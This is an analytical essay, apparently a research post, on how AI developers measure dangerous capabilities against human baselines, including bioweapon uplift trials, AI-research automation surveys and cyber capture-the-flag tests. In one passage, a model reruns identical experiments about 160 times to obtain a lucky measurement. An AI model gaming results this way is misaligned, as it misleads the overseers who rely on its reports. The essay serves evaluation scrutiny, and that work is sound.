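For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert probing on biological or chemical weapons. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable in this field than Mythos 5, which it had already judged below CB-2. It had also concluded that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier.

Skipping the trials is reasonable only if Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, and the automated tests don't clearly show that. On SecureBio's virology test, Opus 5 scored 59%, Mythos 5 scored 56%, and experts averaged 22.1%.

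Dyno Therapeutics provided a better human baseline. Since 2018 it has given the same RNA design task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, with a limit of two to three hours. Anthropic defines two notable results for models, beating the 75th percentile of these people and beating the best of them. Anthropic reports the number of participants, their background, the time limit and the cut-offs, which is more detail than OpenAI's cards give for most of their expert baselines. Opus 5 did modestly better than Mythos 5 overall, and both beat the 75th percentile.

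Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures when both could learn from graded earlier attempts. Anthropic saw this as consistent with Opus 5 being weaker on long scientific projects, and cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger at them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi also described Opus 5 as weaker on biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. That would explain how a model could match Mythos 5 on general tests but be less dangerous.

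The conclusion may well be right, but it is at least as uncertain as the earlier one. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2 without stating what would have put it over, so there is little room for error in judging a model that matches it on automated tests. Anthropic had turned to human trials in February because automated tests could no longer rule out the higher threshold, yet five months later it relied on automated tests to decide that a more capable model didn't need human trials.

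## Human comparisons behind AI research and cyber claims

Developers' safety frameworks also cover models that could speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks. For AI research, the thresholds describe a human worker. Until early 2026, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's High threshold for "AI self-improvement" is performance equal to that of a good mid-career research engineer. Checking a claim about either threshold requires knowing what such a person can do, which the companies have mostly estimated rather than measured.

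### Working hours as a yardstick

Anthropic gives its models programming and machine-learning tasks and converts some of the scores into hours of skilled human work. In one task, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic counts a fourfold speed-up as 4 to 8 hours of human effort.

| Task | Score and the human time it stands for | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
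|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 4× = 4–8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Speeding up low-level code (a "kernel") | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 252× | 190× or 427× | 399× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests = 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |

The fourfold speed-up comes from an expert's reference solution, but Anthropic doesn't state how long the expert took to write it, and its descriptions of these tasks don't mention timing anyone. It mostly introduces the hours with "we estimate" or "estimated to represent". Readers don't know who made the estimates, or whether the estimators had in mind someone who already knew the code. That could change the figure a great deal, since a newcomer may spend most of a day working out what the code does.

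The kernel task shows that the hours are only loosely tied to a model's ability. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working. Its best result with the standard scaffold was just short of the 8-hour mark, but it went well past the 40-hour mark with an experimental one.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "exceeds top human performance thresholds on all these tasks", but its own table shows the model scoring 77.2% on the compiler task, below the 90% threshold. Thresholds that represent an estimated 4 or 8 hours of work are also poor measures of top human performance.

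The same card has a better example from an outside tester, who found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project. The card acknowledges that nobody had measured how long people take to find these insights. The estimate of several days to a week for an experienced engineer came from having people do a simplified version of the task. The card doesn't report how many people did it, but readers can tell what was measured and what was extrapolated.

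OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test made of 20 research and engineering problems that each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. The best model solved 8.33% of them. OpenAI counts this among the results that rule out High, but the test seems harder than the threshold. A good mid-career engineer working alone might also fail most of these problems, so a model could fail them and still be that engineer's equal. Scores from a few such engineers would show whether the test is too hard.

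### One attempt or several

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, based on a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the result to allow several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72 with no change to the model, according to Stein-Perlman on AI Lab Watch.

Suppose that 1 on such a scale stands for an expert's solution. The first score would then suggest a model at about a seventh of the expert's level, and the second a model at nearly three-quarters. A simple case shows how both can be true. If a model produces an expert-level solution on 15% of its attempts and nothing useful on the rest, its average score is 0.15. The best of eight attempts would average 0.73. (This is an illustration. Google's model may have had a different number of attempts and a different spread of scores.)

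Which figure to use depends on whether someone can tell which attempt is best. Stein-Perlman argues that in real AI research they often can. That's clearly right when the goal is faster code, because anyone can run all eight versions and keep the fastest. It's much less true of a laboratory protocol, where finding the best one could take weeks of experiments. If the human expert had one long session, eight attempts by the model are a fair comparison only if they use about as much total time or money.

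Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic in 2025 for giving its models only one attempt at AI research tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic was running 30 trials of each test and reporting the maximum score on most of them. That is more cautious, but it makes the conversion of scores into human hours even harder to interpret. A model that reaches the 8-hour mark once in 30 tries hasn't shown that it can replace a person who would reach it every time.

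Differences in method can also affect scores more than differences between models do. On part of RE-Bench, a research benchmark, Anthropic scored the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. The testing organisation METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why.

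### Asking the staff

By November 2025, Claude models were passing most of these tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic began to rely on its employees' opinions.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| How chosen | Mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | A deliberately broader group, including infrastructure and maintenance staff | Not stated |
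| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | Can it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer now, or might it within three months? |
| Answers | None thought it crossed the threshold | 2 already, 3 likely, 11 unlikely | 1 already, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | 30% to 700%; median 100%, mean 152% | About 4× (geometric mean), number of people not stated |

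The Opus 4.5 survey had the clearest rules. Participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and took notes. Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could automate a junior researcher and their median productivity estimate was below 3×. The median estimate was a 100% gain, or 2×, which is below the limit. The mean was 220%, or 3.2×, which is above it. The median is a sensible choice because a few very large estimates raised the mean, but the margin was thinner than the median alone suggests.

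For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no pass mark in advance. Five of the 16 participants first answered that the model could or probably would replace an entry-level researcher. When Anthropic contacted them, each either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with near-future improvements.

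Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five, since several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But it describes no follow-up with the 11 who answered "unlikely", some of whom may have had too strict a standard in mind. Checking only the "yes" answers can lower the count but not raise it. It is also awkward for employees to defend an answer to the colleagues who are deciding whether the company has reached a threshold. To its credit, Anthropic published the original answers along with the revised ones. A few lines later, it also contradicted its own summary, writing that "some survey respondents felt this would already be true" with sufficiently powerful tools.

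Anthropic did not repeat the follow-up for Mythos Preview, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again. The fairest comparison between the two surveys is therefore of the first answers, which were five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and, if the two groups in the table don't overlap, five of 18 for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview an unusually large advance. Perhaps the model was no closer to replacing a researcher, but it's at least as likely that the surveys couldn't detect the change because they were small and used different people and slightly different wording each time.

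### Why self-reported gains are weak evidence

An employee who reports a gain of 100% is comparing last week's work with an estimate of what they would have done that week without AI. An uplift trial would measure work done without AI, for example by randomly choosing which of a person's tasks they may use the model for and recording how long each one takes.

The reported gain depends partly on who is surveyed. The mean fell from 220% in the first survey to 152% in the second, even though the second covered a newer model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the lower figures to surveying fewer heavy users. In a larger study, 132 engineers and researchers from across Anthropic reported a 50% productivity boost. That study wasn't tied to the same models, so the choice of participants can't explain the whole difference.

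People may also count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped. In the larger study, 8.6% of the tasks done with Claude Code were small improvements that staff said they would normally put off. If Claude takes ten minutes to fix something that would have taken an engineer two hours, people may count nearly two hours saved, even if the engineer would never have fixed it. In that case, the company gained a small fix but saved no time.

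METR (2026) also found signs of inflated estimates in its own survey, in which people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, which METR thinks may be because they knew of earlier research in which people's perceived gains exceeded their actual ones. An early look at participants' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

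Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things that people could mean when they estimate a fourfold gain. Staff might be as productive as if they did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The company might be as productive as if it had four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain because people have to coordinate. Or the tasks staff did last week might have taken four times as long without AI, which is a smaller gain still if they chose those tasks because AI is good at them. Anthropic didn't publish the question people answered, so readers can't tell which meaning applies. It also didn't publish how many people answered.

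### Did AI double the pace of progress?

Anthropic's newer policy has a different threshold for AI research. A model reaches it if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

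Anthropic began with a measurement that involved no people, combining hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score and comparing how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date. An unchanged pace would have ruled out acceleration by AI, but the later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure rests on a single two-month interval between two models.

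Anthropic therefore had to show that something other than AI was responsible. It interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail but doesn't report whether they agreed. Researchers can more easily judge how much AI contributed to one specific advance than how much it affects their productivity in general, so these answers may well be more reliable than the 4× estimate, though they are still recollections from an unstated number of people.

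Anthropic also argued that the measurement is backward-looking, since any acceleration would have come from the models that helped build Mythos Preview. Redwood Research objects that if those weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce a larger one. This objection seems right, so Anthropic's argument offers little reassurance.

The survey result needed explaining too, because a fourfold productivity gain sounds like more than a doubling. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and estimated that staff would need a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40×, to double the pace. It didn't publish the model behind this estimate. Redwood Research did publish a rough one:

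- With computing power held constant, research progress grows as the staff speed-up raised to a power, for which 0.55 is the best guess.
- About two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, and the rest from larger training runs.

A fourfold speed-up then makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, and overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research considers powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and the choice matters a lot:

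| Power | Overall progress if staff are 4× as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

On this model, Anthropic's 40× figure would require a power of about 0.25, lower than any in the table. At the other end, a true fourfold speed-up would already have crossed the threshold.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's staff were not really four times as fast. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess is that they were 1.55× as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. If so, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview hadn't doubled the pace of progress, but its staff survey was a poor measure of the speed-up and shouldn't be used as evidence.

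Anthropic gave most weight to its daily experience of using the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one of several failures it published, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, many of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. These examples are useful, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, so they don't show how often the model or junior researchers fail in these ways.

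### "High school", "collegiate" and "professional" hacking

To test cyber capabilities, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants search for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. It sorted the challenges into sets named after human skill levels (high school, collegiate and professional). In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 46% of the high school set and 13% of each of the other two, and rated its cyber risk as low.

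OpenAI's o1 scored 13% on professional challenges, but that score doesn't show how it compared with a professional. The GPT-5.4 card explains that an in-house cybersecurity expert judged what level of knowledge and skill each challenge required, and the cyber sections of the o1 and GPT-5.4 cards give no human scores. If a typical professional working alone would solve 80% of the set, o1 was far behind, but if they would solve only 15%, it was about level.

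OpenAI also allowed o1 12 attempts at each challenge. A model that solves a challenge on 5% of its attempts has about a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12. Allowing repeated attempts is a reasonable way to test for danger, since an attacker can usually try again, but it makes the score even less comparable to a high school student's result in a single contest.

The labels also do not reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model. o1 did equally well on the collegiate and professional sets. In a separate set of challenges from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.4 solved all five rated hard but only 14 of the 17 rated medium. With so few challenges, this could be chance, but different things may also be hard for models than for people.

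Scores on the professional set soon rose. Stein-Perlman noted on AI Lab Watch that deep research, OpenAI's web-searching system, solved 70% of it without internet access. OpenAI still said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional challenges, but didn't state what score would be sufficient. As with o3's biology results, readers couldn't tell how OpenAI got from the score to the conclusion. A human score would have helped, because 70% might be better than most professionals manage.

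By March 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting the high school and collegiate sets and was using the professional challenges alongside two other tests, one on real web vulnerabilities and one on operations across a simulated network. It described the weaknesses of all three and explained that excelling at them is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It treated GPT-5.4 as High for cyber capabilities, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex shortly before, because the model met all of the company's "canary thresholds" and OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High. Readers now know what role the tests play, which answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. But OpenAI's written account of the tests doesn't give the values of the canary thresholds, so readers still can't tell what score on the professional set would be high enough.

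Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, and its human comparisons are also limited. The Mythos Preview card reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network "estimated to take an expert over 10 hours", but doesn't state who made the estimate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation came closer to measuring how much a model helps people when it tested Opus 4.6's ability to assist cybersecurity specialists with real tasks. The testing uncovered previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't report how the specialists would have done without the model.

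## Uplift trials published in full and the reasons for withholding detail

System cards often leave out how many people took part in a trial, how long they had or how uncertain the result is. Other researchers have published trials of some of the same models in much more detail, and their reports help show which omissions were avoidable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus, using materials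 chosen for safety. They received goals but no instructions.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. The ratio of those rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

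Other results tended to favour the models. Participants with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial to combine all five tasks, the researchers estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

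The upper limit, 2.62, is the most useful number for a safety decision. It is just below 2.8, the highest ratio Anthropic considered acceptable in a realistic trial in 2025. The comparison is rough, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. More skilled users might have gained more, since four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

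### What the researchers disclosed

The next table sets details from the trial beside gaps in the developers' cards.

| Detail | Hong and colleagues | A developer's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At most two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant methods; 81% undergraduates | GPT-4o card: "novices", undefined |
| Group sizes | 77 and 76, with 25 people who missed too many sessions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card: none |
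| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Claude 4 card: "up to two days", hours not stated |
| Models | Named, with dates for two added partway through | GPT-6 Astra card: cites laboratory studies without naming the models |
| AI use by the control group | Blocked; 4 of 76 admitted occasional use | Claude 4 card: no rule mentioned |
| Grading | Assessors didn't know who had models | Mythos Preview virology trial: graders not named |
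| Uncertainty | Intervals for the main results | Claude 4 card: "±" undefined |
| Changes | Listed, with reasons | Mythos Preview card: revised an Opus 4.5 score without explanation |

The researchers also published their plans and analysis code, which reveal some weak points. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value and replaced the statistical test they had first registered. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group.

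The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped to fund this trial, and staff from all three companies helped to design and run it. The study met a reporting standard that the companies' own system cards do not meet. Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's documentation in 2024, was a senior author.

Before releasing a model, Amazon's researchers worked with the firm Nemesys Insights to study attack planning with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes much of their method, even though attack planning is harder to be open about than harmless tasks. It defines a novice separately for each type of weapon. For biology, a novice is someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but hasn't finished a degree in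 the field.

Amazon's trial had three groups. One planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with the model's help. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the researchers published the rating scales. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer can evidently publish its definition of a novice, its trial design and even the field that caused concern without publishing the participants' plans.

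### The "4.16 times" result

A second study seems to contradict the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

That headline figure overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers label the interval around the headline figure, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. An odds ratio compares successes per failure, so it exceeds the ratio of success rates whenever a model helps. On the cell culture task in the laboratory trial, for instance, the success rate was 1.25 times as high with models, but the odds ratio was about 1.8.

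*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), repeats the 4.16 figure as a gain in accuracy. Readers can correct this error only because Zhang and colleagues also give the percentages.

The gain is large even after that correction. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. But the design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Six of the eight problem sets relied on the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern, not randomly. A few participants also found questions from two public tests online.

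Novices with models did no better than those without on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they think this turned a search problem into a reading exercise. If so, one document was enough to remove the measured uplift. If a developer reports only that its control group had "internet access", readers can't check whether the materials it gave participants had a similar effect.

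### How both results can be right

The models' age doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because both relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The laboratory participants also got GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Safeguards don't explain the gap either, because the safety classifiers were switched off only in the laboratory trial, which found less uplift.

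The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. When the task is to produce a written answer, a model can write the whole answer. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the model's advice, notice when it is wrong and try again. Models often gave the laboratory participants incorrect DNA sequences, and people who had never done such work would have struggled to notice the errors.

The outcome measures widened the gap because Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while the main laboratory outcome required success at three difficult tasks. The largest possible improvement over the control group also differed. It was twentyfold on the computer, where the control result was 5%, but only 1.8-fold in cell culture, where it was 55%.

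When a developer reports "significant uplift" without scores, as Anthropic did for its chemistry trial of Mythos 5, readers can't tell whether the result resembles the modest gain measured in laboratory work or the large gain measured in computer-based tasks. To judge that, they need to know what participants did, how the developer scored it, how well the control group performed and which model participants used. The model matters because neither published study tested one from 2026.

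Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. They recommend separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. According to a later analysis they cite, trials like the laboratory one understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. The laboratory trial can't settle that dispute because its interval includes both no effect and a substantial effect.

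### The Los Alamos pilot

In the o1-preview card of September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a small pilot study from Los Alamos.

This is probably the project OpenAI had announced, or grew out of it. OpenAI gave model access to the researchers, who thank two of its employees, including Tejal Patwardhan, the first author of OpenAI's January 2024 trial. But the researchers don't mention the announcement, and Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research funds, so the link is an inference.

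Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day biology exercise, five with o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. Four people with o1 and three without it finished within two attempts. Laboratory analysis confirmed the right product for three of the four who used o1 and two of the three who did not. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it half the time. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference between the groups.

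Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also don't think regulators or designers currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record each mistake at each stage and watch how people use the model. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Observations like this could suggest safeguards, such as having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

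Detailed observation is valuable, and tracking 22 steps in the larger trial revealed more than its main outcome did. But differences between people are a reason to randomise and recruit more participants, and developers need a yes-or-no answer when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. With five people per group, researchers can't separate the model's effect from luck, even if they describe what happened in detail.

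By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Like the correction OpenAI applied in January 2024, this makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, which suits safety decisions better than a very strict or very lenient threshold.

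The pilot's researchers also suggest a rule for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with access to the model should have about 100 people, enough to catch successes that happen 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

### What is hard to run

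Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. Only one was employed by an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, so the interviews are more informative about the difficulties of this research than about developers' reasons for secrecy. Hong was one of the interviewers, so they weren't independent of the large laboratory trial.

Some of the difficulties the interviewees describe are reasons to report more. The interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners with generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial therefore needs to report participants' experience with AI as well as biology. Another interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. A third expected more cheating than in drug trials, because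 people in the control group can easily get a chatbot.

A developer testing its own model has an advantage because it can keep the version fixed throughout a trial, and so can state it in a few words.

### Which omissions the reasons justify

The most serious reason to withhold detail is that it might help an attacker. Researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, because of security or proprietary concerns. Paskov and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Claude 4 card as an example of a card that reports results but omits methodological details for safety reasons.

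The risk of helping an attacker justifies withholding the tasks, the best answers and the scoring rubric. Anthropic's list of 18 critical failures, for instance, would show an attacker what to get right. Scores for each stage of an attack are a harder case, because they could show where a model's advice is most reliable. But the sample size, the hours worked, the graders' qualifications and the meaning of "±" reveal nothing dangerous.

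Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even publishing evidence of uplift might draw attention to what models can do. They still published it, without operational detail, because concealing it would also keep it from people who could respond. Developers that publish an uplift ratio have already accepted this risk, and also reporting the number of participants doesn't increase it.

Contamination is a good reason to keep test questions private, since both models and human participants may find the answers online. Publishing one example would do little harm, though. OpenAI could publish one of the 60 questions in its tacit-knowledge test, stop using it and still have 59. Publishing the experts' scores or how much time they had would not contaminate the test.

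Commercial secrecy can justify withholding the prompts and software that a developer uses to get the best performance from a model, and sometimes a test that belongs to a contractor. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a control group had six people. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, but they add that this depends on who has the bargaining power. A developer that commissions a trial usually has enough power to insist on that right.

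The time and labor required are a strong reason not to run a trial with every release. The 153 laboratory participants spent about 22,600 hours in total. The paper came out six months after the last session, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less than three months apart. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running large trials occasionally and using them to build tests that developers can repeat with little effort on each new model.

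A developer that relies on an older trial still needs to identify it. OpenAI may have meant the two laboratory studies described here when it cited "previous wet-lab uplift studies" for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, since its employees assisted with both. These studies are public, so OpenAI could have named them without revealing anything.

Cost also doesn't explain why a developer would omit facts about a trial it has already run, since it knows how many people it paid and for how long. A short testing window might excuse leaving those facts out on release day, but the developer can add them later.

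For material that really is sensitive, the interviewees recommended independent advisory boards and different levels of access for different readers, as alternatives to publishing everything or nothing. A board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial, then authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board, so it wasn't wholly independent. A similar board could provide the independent statement that STREAM accepts in place of sensitive details.
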